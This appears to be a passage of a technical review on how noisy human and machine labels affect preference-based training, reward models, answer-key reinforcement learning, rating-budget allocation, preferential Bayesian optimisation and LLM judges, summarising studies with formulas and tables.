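Counting every mismatch as a mistake would give a flip rate of 42% for running, but a verdict from 50 people contains very little random error. Some mismatches were ties, which the simulated labeller never gave, and others probably came from different ideas of the task. The figure that people had taught to walk was actually running.

Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. These policies scored lower than policies trained on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), with no clear difference for running. Policies trained on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement scored worst on every task. Gooding and Mansoor had found a similar pattern in reward models for summaries.

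In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences, and they corrupted 5% to 50% of these by flipping labels at random, drawing choices from the Bradley-Terry model, or adding normal noise to each answer's score. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This acceleration makes sense if flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the noise rate, because going from 40% to 45% then halves the remaining signal. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only at 50%.

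A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage. Discarding close pairs did, but only with the two kinds of noise that fall mostly on such pairs. With those kinds of noise, it helped even when it removed more than half of the data. However, Gao, Alon and Metzler used the true reward model to find the close pairs, which a real developer would not have.

### Flipped preferences in recent models

Recent experiments consistently show that plain DPO gets worse as more labels are flipped. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports results for two language models on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate against the starting model by 5 to 9 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 16 to 19 points. DR-DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, lost only 4 to 12 points at 40%.

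But DR-DPO was already 3 to 15 points ahead with no labels flipped. Human errors in the original datasets may explain part of that lead. The lead could also come from some other effect of the changed loss, such as how far the policy moves from its starting point.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives stronger reason to suspect other effects. It compares each method with plain DPO trained on unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no net damage. Plain DPO fell to 45.9% with 10% flips and 34.5% with 30%. The paper's method, which weights pairs by how reliable their labels seem, reached 53.4% with 10% flips and 55.1% with 30%. A method that only undid the added flips would reach 50% at best, and errors in the original labels can't explain why the paper's method did slightly better with more flips.

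*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a rival method that estimates, for each pair, the probability that the label is right, flipped or really a tie. In the paper's own tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method beat the others at every flip rate from 5% to 30%. But *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method's corrections fall on flipped pairs no more often than chance. If so, it did better for some reason other than finding the wrong labels.

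### Wrong answers in the key

Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test, because researchers can tell which labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The labels are the answers in the key, which people or other models wrote.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference. Beyond that, tolerance depended on the model. Qwen models, which had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above. Llama models learned the wrong answers almost as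 fast as the right ones. After further pretraining on mathematical text and then training on worked solutions, a Llama model improved even with 70% wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined the data behind a claim by Shao and colleagues (2025) that training on a completely wrong answer key scored within 5% of training on a correct one on a mathematics benchmark. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, often because the problem had several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise a different notation. After Zhu and Kang removed these, training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

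Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. Annotators had written database queries for 600 questions, and 62% of these items contained errors. They corrected the errors by hand and trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original version were clearly less accurate. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help, and in the mathematics experiments it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

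| Study | Task and model | Wrong labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Robot control | 10%, random | Often poor performance |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Standing, walking, running | Human labels, 25–42% mismatched at first | Better early, 7 to 35 points lower late in training |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Summaries and dialogue, 0.77 billion parameters | 5–50%, three kinds | Damage accelerates; similar for all kinds |
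| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | Dialogue and summaries, two language models | 20% or 40% flipped | Plain DPO loses 5–9 or 16–19 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles, 1.5–8 billion | Up to 90% of the key | Little loss up to 30%, then depends on the model |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics, 7 billion | 10–100% of the key | Accuracy 1.5% to 9.8% lower |
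| Zhu and Kang | Database queries, 32–685 billion | Human errors in 62% of items | Accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

The results of the two studies of answer keys differ less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5% when a tenth of the key was wrong, which Rahman and colleagues might well have described as close to clean. Rahman and colleagues may also have overstated their noise, because if 16% of their replacement answers were actually correct, a nominal 70% of wrong answers would really be 59%.

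Corrections that fail on answer keys may still work on comparisons, which have only two possible labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that standard methods estimate the chance of one label turning into another, while the possible wrong answers to a problem form an open set.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether noisy rewards only delay learning or change its final result. They analyse GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely.

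Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the false-negative rate, the chance that a right answer gets 0, and $\delta_{FP}$ the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer gets 1. Right answers then earn $1-\delta_{FN}$ on average, and wrong ones earn $\delta_{FP}$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and one that guesses has a $J$ of 0. If the checker errs with the same probability ε on right and wrong answers, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$. Random flips shrink the signal in comparisons by the same factor.

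Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. When $J$ is positive, the wrong answers die out, only more slowly as $J$ falls. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at $J$ = 0.5. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero the wrong answers take over. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved at any $J$, because $1-p$ is then zero.

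They tested this on Python programming with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
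| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ mattered as predicted, and a value only slightly below zero destroyed the model's ability. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

False negatives did less harm than false positives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for late training, but under that formula the share of wrong answers should fall as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them, which would make false negatives more harmful. The equation for $dp/dt$ explains the result better. With 87% of answers wrong at the start, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with only false negatives.

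The claim that noise affects only the speed of training depends on two assumptions. One is that training has no KL penalty. With a penalty, a lower $J$ leaves the policy closer to the starting model, so noise also changes the final result.

The other assumption is that the checker's errors are independent. If the key for one problem is wrong, every right answer to that problem gets 0. The false-negative rate is then 1, and $J$ is $-\delta_{FP}$, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the answer in the key. More accurate keys for other problems don't change this. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model itself, so it gave them often and earned more reward from the wrong key than from the right one. The average $J$ can therefore be above zero even while the model is learning the wrong answer to many problems.

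### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Removing errors from a reward model does not guarantee faster training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call a reward model perfectly accurate if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. Such a model could still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Policy-gradient training relies on differences in score, so it would then be slow.

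Let $V$ be the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts at the start of training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least

$$t \ge c\,V^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the policy and the size of the improvement. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. A low variance rules out fast learning, but a high one does not guarantee it.

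To test this, they treated one reward model as the true objective and trained five others to imitate it. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together, and put all the models on a common scale. Over the answers of a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, the squeezed version had a variance of 0.11, while the five imitations had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The imitations ranked only 59% to 66% of that policy's answers correctly, but the policy still improved faster with less accurate models than with the squeezed version. For the first couple of epochs, it improved more with one of the imitations than with the true reward.

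That advantage did not last with longer training against the imitations, as true quality levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, so a reward model needs both. In best-of-n, by contrast, only the order of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

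Given enough labels, random flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. At a flip rate of 25%, the variance of small gaps falls to a quarter of its original value, which raises the minimum training time by a factor of about 1.6. Losses corrected for the flips restore the gaps. Scaling up the rewards would also restore them if all the gaps had shrunk equally. Best-of-n would need neither change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

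### Why the results differ

The number of wrong labels matters less than where they fall. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong, but every error is in the 30% of pairs where one answer is much longer. Two-thirds of the labels in that group are wrong, so a model that can recognise such pairs will learn the opposite of what people want there. Random flips at the same overall rate would leave every group with 60% of its signal. Concentrated errors probably explain why plain DPO did so badly when Xu and colleagues used features of the answers to choose which labels to flip.

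Errors on close pairs should do the least harm, because the wrongly chosen answer is only slightly worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference in harm between these and other errors at equal rates, so the advantage may be small in practice. Errors on close pairs are easier to remove, though, if the developer can tell which pairs are close.

Noise also does more damage when a developer uses a small set of ratings to make a single choice. Suppose one trained model beats another in 55% of comparisons, and the developer picks whichever wins more of 100 comparisons. With perfect labels, the developer picks the better model about 84% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, that falls to about 73%. Training on tens of thousands of comparisons averages over far more errors, so a developer who can afford only a few careful ratings should probably use them for evaluation.

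Most of the preference experiments are weak evidence about human error, because their flips are independent or follow a simple rule, and the "clean" labels often come from people who also made mistakes. If 16% of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% raises the total to about 30%. The experiment then measures the effect of raising the error rate from 16% to 30%, but not the effect of the original 16%. Zhu and Kang's database study avoids this problem by comparing human errors with corrected labels, but its error rate of 62% is far above the usual estimates for preference data.

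On this evidence, plain training can tolerate random errors in 10% to 20% of labels, although it loses several points of win rate that more data could largely recover. Systematic errors are a better reason to intervene, but they are also the errors that a correction with a single flip rate handles worst.

### Testing plain against corrected training

A decisive experiment would start with about 10,000 comparisons that ordinary annotators have already labelled. A second panel, drawn from the same population but with more time and better tools, would judge every pair again. The developer would then train four policies from the same starting model:

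1. Plain DPO on the original labels.
2. A corrected loss on the original labels, with the flip rate estimated from a sample of repeated ratings.
3. Plain DPO on the panel's labels.
4. Plain DPO on the panel's labels after random flips, at the rate at which the original labels differed from them.

All four need equal tuning effort and should be compared at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so that a method can't win merely by moving further from it. New raters would compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced each one.

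If the first policy does as well as the third, the original errors were harmless and need no correction. If the third is better and the second closes most of the gap, correction is worthwhile. If the second beats the third, something other than repairing labels contributed to its success. The fourth policy shows whether human errors do more harm than random ones.

Detecting that one policy beats another 53% of the time would take about 2,200 comparisons if the new raters made no mistakes, and about 6,000 if a fifth of their choices were wrong.

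## How to spend a small number of ratings

Many projects can collect only a few dozen or a few hundred human ratings. They can use these to test more candidates, to have more raters judge each candidate, or to make comparisons chosen for what the answers would reveal. Researchers disagree about which is best, partly because they want different things from the ratings. One developer wants to know which of two systems is better, another needs a single good hearing-aid setting, and a third is training a reward model.

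### What small samples can show

Suppose people compare the answers of a new model with those of an old one. The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the new model's true win rate differs from 50% by $\delta$, the number of comparisons needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{4\,\delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Random flips shrink δ, so they quickly raise the required number. The table assumes 80% power.

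| True win rate | Perfect labels | 16% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,600 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,700 | 3,100 |
| 60% | 190 | 420 | 780 |
| 70% | 47 | 100 | 190 |

With 200 perfect comparisons, a test detects a true win rate of 55% only 29% of the time. When it does, the observed win rate overstates the true one, because it must reach about 57% to count as significant.

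Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked how often real comparisons are this close. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, half were at least 32 points away from an even split, a gap that 26 votes can detect with 90% power. The closest tenth were within about 8 points, and detecting a gap that small takes around 400 votes or more. Margins of 10 points or less occurred in 17.6% of these Arena pairs, 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between coding models. Close pairs are probably more common than in this Arena sample, since pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes.

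Lee advises developers to run a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and put the observed margin into the formula. In the worked example, a win rate of 56% in 50 judgements implies that the full study needs about 730. But the pilot is too small to estimate the margin reliably. Its standard error is 7 points, so the true win rate could easily be 50%, which would leave no difference to detect, or 65%, which would take about 120 judgements to detect. Developers would do better to decide what margin would matter in practice and calculate the number of judgements from that.

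Lee proves that choosing prompts more cleverly can't substantially reduce the number of comparisons needed when the difference between two systems is spread evenly over many types of prompt. In that case, it is enough to judge each type in proportion to how often it occurs. Choosing prompts can help much more when the difference is concentrated in a few types. If a new model wins 70% of comparisons on a tenth of prompts and ties on the rest, its overall win rate is 52%. Detecting that takes 4,900 comparisons across all prompts, but 47 are enough on the prompts where the model is better. The developer first has to find those prompts with a separate round of screening, and the result then applies only to them. Lee found that in most of the real comparisons, the difference was spread over many types of prompt.

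Lee also recommends curated benchmarks, arguing that they reduce variation between prompts and produce larger margins. The paper's own figures give this little support. Among well-sampled pairs, the median margin was 29 points on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, and 32 on the Arena.

Extra information helps more than rearranging the same number of votes. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine to predict every label and human labels to correct the machine's bias. To minimise the variance of the final estimate, the method chooses which records people should label. On Arena votes, it matched the precision of random labelling with 37% to 48% fewer human labels, at budgets of 30% to 50% of the records.

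Ranking many systems takes fewer comparisons per pair than testing one pair, because each result also helps to place the other systems. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a listening study of 24 transcription systems. It defined power as the probability of recovering the right ranking, and found that 80 listeners making 30 comparisons each would give 90% power. That is 2,400 comparisons for 276 possible pairs, or fewer than nine per pair. The study itself collected 3,180 judgements from 106 people.

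### More items or more raters

If only the average quality of each system matters, it is best to collect one rating on each of many items, for the reason that Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette gave for genetic algorithms. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how a panel of raters will label emotions in dialogue. On one dataset, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.22. On the other two datasets, the second vote also reduced the error by less than half as much as the first. Spreading votes evenly over items therefore beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 combinations tested, and the difference was significant in 14.

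The best allocation of ratings can reverse when a test has to measure the split of opinion on each item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two comments can have the same majority label although one is much more contested. Suppose 60% of the population would call a comment offensive. Two independent panels of five people will differ by 24 percentage points on average, so a model that predicts the split perfectly will often look wrong. Two panels of 100 will differ by less than six points on average.

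*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) compared adding items with adding raters per item on five datasets of categories. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues) made the same comparison on seven datasets with numerical models. Both found that adding raters often made tests more reliable than adding items did. In *Forest vs Tree*, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for reliable tests if each item had more than ten.

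Those studies treated every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled whole raters as well as items in two datasets. One, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety. The other, Toxicity, has about 108,000 social media comments, which raters judged in batches of 20. For each test, they simulated one model that answered exactly like the human raters and another with 30% of its answers altered at random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show that the first model was better.

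| Dataset | Quantity compared | Ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Majority label | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Split of opinion | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity | Majority label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity | Split of opinion | 1,000 | 20 |

Measuring how raters were split took fewer ratings in total but many more per item. For majority labels, the best number of raters per item varied from 1 to 40, probably because raters are more divided about some kinds of item. If 60% of people hold the majority view, a single rater gives the majority label 60% of the time, while the majority vote of a panel gives it 68% of the time with five raters and about 90% with 41.

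The simulations also show that ignoring who gave each rating can lead an analyst to underestimate how many ratings are needed. When Pandita and colleagues treated the ratings in Toxicity as if raters did not work in batches, the test of majority labels seemed to need only 500 ratings instead of 2,500.

Their item counts are too low for most real uses, though. A thousand ratings with 100 raters per item cover only ten conversations. That was enough because the simulated flaw affected all conversations alike. A real model might be unsafe only when users ask about medicines, and ten conversations could easily miss that.

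### Finding one good candidate

Ratings should be allocated differently for comparing systems than for choosing a winner from many candidates. Suppose 100 ratings are available, the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 2. Rating 100 candidates once each is best for estimating the group's average, but it is a poor way to find a good candidate, as the table shows.

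| Plan for 100 ratings | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 100 candidates, one rating each | 1.12 |
| 25 candidates, four ratings each | 1.39 |
| 10 candidates, ten ratings each | 1.30 |
| 50 candidates once, then five more ratings for each of the top ten | about 1.6 |

The last plan does best because it stops collecting ratings for candidates that already look poor. It still treats candidates as unrelated, so it doesn't use one candidate's score to estimate another's. With hearing-aid settings and images, though, a candidate close to a good one is probably good too.

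### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses that similarity to find a good candidate from comparisons alone. Most versions use a model that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published in 2005, which Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, set out in detail. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each candidate by numbers, such as the gain in each frequency band, and give its unknown value $f(x)$ a Gaussian process prior. This says that before any comparisons the values follow a joint normal distribution, and that similar candidates have strongly correlated values.
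2. Let the user choose between two candidates. The chance that $x$ beats $x'$ is $\Phi\big((f(x)-f(x'))/\sqrt2\,\tau\big)$, which is Thurstone's formula with τ as the standard deviation of the rater's noise. Statisticians call this a probit likelihood.
3. Combine the prior with all the choices so far to estimate every candidate's value and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Use a selection rule to pick the next pair, and return to step 2.

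Step 3 has no exact formula, so Chu and Ghahramani first looked for the most probable values:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \left[-\sum_n \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x_n^+)-f(x_n^-)}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right) + \tfrac12\, f^\top K^{-1} f\right]$$

Here $x_n^+$ is the winner of comparison $n$, $x_n^-$ is the loser, and $K$ contains the prior covariances. The first term is small when the values agree with the choices, and the second is large when similar candidates get very different values. A normal distribution centred on $\hat f$ then approximates the uncertainty.

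For example, suppose that each candidate's value starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the rater's noise, τ, is also 1, and that A and B are uncorrelated. If A beats B once, A's expected value rises to 0.40 and B's falls to −0.40. The expected value of a third candidate, C, which has a correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B, rises to 0.32 although nobody has tried it. If the rater's noise is three times as large, A's expected value rises only to 0.18. A mistaken choice does limited harm because the model allows for error in every answer.

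The selection rule in step 4 matters a lot. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) modelled the result of each pairing directly, with a logistic curve instead of the probit. They scored a candidate by its average chance of beating all the others, which extends the Borda count to a continuous range. Their preferred rule, duelling Thompson sampling, draws one plausible set of preferences at random from the model and picks the best candidate under it. The opponent is the candidate whose chance of beating the first is least certain.

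A rule that selects the pair with the least predictable result would keep comparing two equally good candidates, because their chances remain 50–50 even after a thousand comparisons. Duelling Thompson sampling moves on to other pairs because each answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the probability of each winning.

González and colleagues tested the rules on four mathematical functions of one or two variables, with simulated choices. Duelling Thompson sampling consistently did best. An older rule based on expected improvement did poorly because it returned too often to candidates that already looked good, and choosing pairs at random led to a worse candidate. On one function with a grid of about a thousand points, 200 comparisons were enough for duelling Thompson sampling, while a method that ignored similarity between points had almost converged after 4,000.

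The short sessions used for hearing aids depend on similarity between settings. One yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, or 0.37 bits if 16% of answers are wrong. At that error rate, the 24 comparisons in Balling and colleagues' app provide fewer than nine bits, but identifying one of its 2,197 settings takes about eleven. The app can still succeed because neighbouring settings sound alike and the user would be happy with many of them.

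### Many dimensions

The number of possible candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, and so does the number of comparisons needed to cover them. A Gaussian process also becomes slow, because its computing time rises with the cube of the number of comparisons. In a ten-variable test by Cercola and colleagues, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. They replaced it with a neural reward model and calculated uncertainty only for the network's last layer, which let them use all 4,000 allotted comparisons.

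Menn and colleagues kept the Gaussian process but restricted the search to a small region around the best candidate so far. One of their methods, TuRPBO, enlarges the region after several new candidates in a row beat the current best, and shrinks it after several failures. Others estimate from nearby comparisons which direction improves the objective, then step that way. With $d$ variables, each step takes about $d$ comparisons, so the budget of ten comparisons per variable allows about ten steps.

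Menn and colleagues tested the methods on problems with 6 to 102 variables. Local search did better than global search when there were many variables and the best region was small. Global search remained competitive on smooth problems with few variables, and purely local methods were unreliable without a good starting point. In the largest task, controlling a simulated walking robot with 102 variables, TuRPBO finished with the best result. But the task used 1,020 comparisons after 510 random trials, far more than one person would tolerate. A program also made all the choices, and Menn and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less consistent and may find some candidates indistinguishable.

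### Searches with real people

For real users, it may be better to get more from each question. Rajagopalan and colleagues did this in the image study where a person with a picture in mind picks the closest of four candidates. If the four have values $f_1$ to $f_4$, the chance of picking image $w$ is

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{f_j}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model extended to four options. One pick can supply up to two bits, twice as much as a choice between two. They also reduced the number of variables. Their search bends, stretches and rotates the features inside the image generator, which takes far fewer numbers than the roughly 16,000 that describe an image there.

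After 50 rounds, the images scored 0.936 on a standard measure of similarity to the target, where 1 is identical. When a program replaced the person and picked the most similar image by the same measure, the score was 0.925. On a second measure, people also beat a program that picked images by that measure. This is surprising, but the gaps are small and, with three runs per target, may be partly luck. People did clearly better than methods that optimised a general aesthetic score. Two of those methods produced visibly poor images with very high aesthetic scores but similarity to the target below 0.70. Thirty outside volunteers also judged the final images, and Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that their method outperformed the others.

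The hearing-aid studies are still the better evidence that the approach helps users, because the listeners chose between the old and new settings afterwards. The table compares the lengths of these searches and the simulated ones.

| Search | Variables | Who chose | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balling and colleagues, hearing aids | 3 | Users | Up to 24 pairs |
| Ni and colleagues, hearing aids | 5 | Eight listeners | 28 pairs |
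| Rajagopalan and colleagues, images | Image distortions | People | 50 choices from four |
| González and colleagues, test functions | 1–2 | Simulation | 200 pairs |
| Menn and colleagues, functions and robots | 6–102 | Simulation | 10 pairs per variable |

### Duelling bandits

Some optimisation happens while people are using the product. A search engine might mix results from two ranking methods and record which ones users click. Testing a poor method this way gives those users worse results. Researchers call learning from such comparisons during use the duelling bandit problem, after the problem of a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

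They measure success by regret. Let $a^*$ be the option that beats every other more than half the time, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the two options shown in round $t$. A common definition of regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac12\Big[P(a^* \succ a_t) + P(a^* \succ b_t) - 1\Big]$$

If the best option beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, a round with A and B adds 0.15 to the regret, the average of the two margins over 50%. Showing the best option against itself adds nothing, so a good algorithm gradually stops experimenting. When opinions are divided, there may be no option that beats all the others. Researchers then define the best option in other ways, such as the one that wins the most majority contests.

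Sparring, the method that needed 4,000 comparisons in González and colleagues' test, is a bandit algorithm. It runs two ordinary bandit algorithms, one for each side of the pair, and has to try every option at least once. Trying every option is reasonable with five ranking methods but not with a thousand hearing-aid settings. Regret is also the wrong measure for a fitting session, because a bad setting takes up a few seconds of the user's time and only the final choice matters.

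### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

A reward model has to predict preferences over a wide range of answers, so the most useful comparison is the one that teaches it most. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) takes its measure from Fisher information, which is how much an observation is expected to narrow down a model's parameters. If the network turns each answer into a list of numbers and a final linear layer converts them into a score, a comparison supplies the information

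$$p(1-p)\,vv^\top$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins and $v$ is the difference between the two lists. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for an even match, but two nearly identical answers have a $v$ close to zero. The best pairs therefore have moderately different scores. With a single parameter, information peaks at a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

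Wrong labels make the most informative gap smaller. At a flip rate of 16%, it falls to about 1.7, and a comparison at that gap supplies only about a quarter of the information that the best comparison would supply without flips. A rule that ignores flips will therefore choose pairs that are somewhat too easy.

Zhou and Biyik (2026) use a related measure in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They draw many plausible reward models and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the average prediction. If every model gives a pair 50–50 odds, the difference is zero, since the answer would not show which model is right. If half of the models are 95% sure of A and the other half are 95% sure of B, the answer provides 0.71 bits of information. With 16% of labels flipped, it provides only 0.29 bits.

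Such methods learn faster than random selection in most tests. *Reviving The Classics* reports strong results across several language models and finds that comparing answers to different prompts makes labelling much more efficient. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested its method on Anthropic's dialogue data by having the trained reward models choose among eight answers. Two other reward models judged the chosen answers. The improvement was largest over a simpler active method and smaller over D-optimal design, a classical way of choosing informative experiments.

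The results with human labels are weaker. Zhou and Biyik's main experiments used simulated choices between clips of robots. When they used labels from crowdworkers, none of the active methods beat the same method with randomly chosen comparisons. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels, so tiredness and distraction could not affect them. Even so, a rival active method did worse than random selection on one of the language models tested. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection for DPO with the same number of labels and found random selection hard to beat. Cercola and colleagues note that the 2017 team that trained robots from human comparisons had already found that performance on some tasks got worse when they asked about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most.

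One likely cause is that pairs that confuse the models also confuse people. Such pairs are very informative when a simulated rater always knows the right answer, but real raters may guess. In Metcalf and colleagues' robot experiments, the pairs that raters agreed on least produced the worst policies. Active selection also changes the training data, which may then include too few ordinary answers. A language model's answers may also already be varied enough that a random sample covers most of what the reward model needs to learn.

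### Which allocation suits which purpose

A developer comparing two systems pools the ratings, so they can rely on noise averaging out. It is best to collect one rating on each of many prompts and to use many raters, so that no one person's habits dominate. The developer should set the number of ratings in advance, based on the smallest difference worth acting on. If the split of opinion matters, as with offensive content, 20 to 100 raters per item are worth buying. The budget must then grow too, so that there are still enough items to represent what users will ask, and ten are too few.

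Training a reward model also pools ratings, so random selection with one rating per pair is a sensible default. An active method is worth its extra complexity only if it has beaten random selection with labels from the raters the developer will use. Success with simulated labels isn't enough, because active selection may favour the pairs that people rate least reliably.

Adaptive questions help most clearly in a search for one good candidate, especially if candidates resemble one another and there are only a few variables. Such a search also favours candidates that were rated too highly by mistake, so some of the ratings should go to a blind test of the winner against the starting point. Twenty comparisons give 80% power to detect an improvement that the user prefers 80% of the time.

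No way of allocating ratings reduces a bias that the raters share. A developer who suspects such a bias should therefore use some of the ratings on pairs where the better answer is known from another source, even if this leaves fewer for everything else.

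## Whether machine raters remove the problem

Instead of collecting human ratings, a developer can have a machine do the rating. Many developers already ask a language model, known as an LLM judge, to score answers or choose between them. Others write a list of criteria for a model to check, or run a program that tests whether an answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether these substitutes remove the noise in human ratings or replace it with errors that are harder to notice.

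### Cheap and steady, but still biased

The main attraction of a machine judge is its low price. Ghafouri and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 human ratings at $5,000. Choosing the best of 64 answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 640,000 scores, or $320,000 at that rate, and a training run may need millions. A machine judge can supply them all without fatigue. With random sampling switched off, it also gives nearly the same score each time it rates the same answer.

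Consistent machine ratings remove random error but not bias. LLM judges often favour long and flattering answers, as Frankel, Zhu and colleagues note in *ABC-Align* (2026). The models that serve as judges usually learned from human ratings, so they can inherit the biases that raters share and add some of their own.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, each human rating adds random error with a variance of 1, and a machine judge adds a fixed error for each answer with a variance of 0.5. One person's rating then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and the machine's has 0.82. The average of three people reaches 0.87, but the average of a thousand scores from the same machine is still 0.82. (Any bias that the people and the machine have in common would lower all of these figures.)

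Changes that should make no difference can also alter a machine judge's verdict. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. Developers therefore check judges against human ratings before relying on them. For this purpose, Bavaresco (2025) assembled 20 datasets with human annotations, on tasks from translation to dialogue, and compared 11 models with those annotations.

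### High correlation and poor choices

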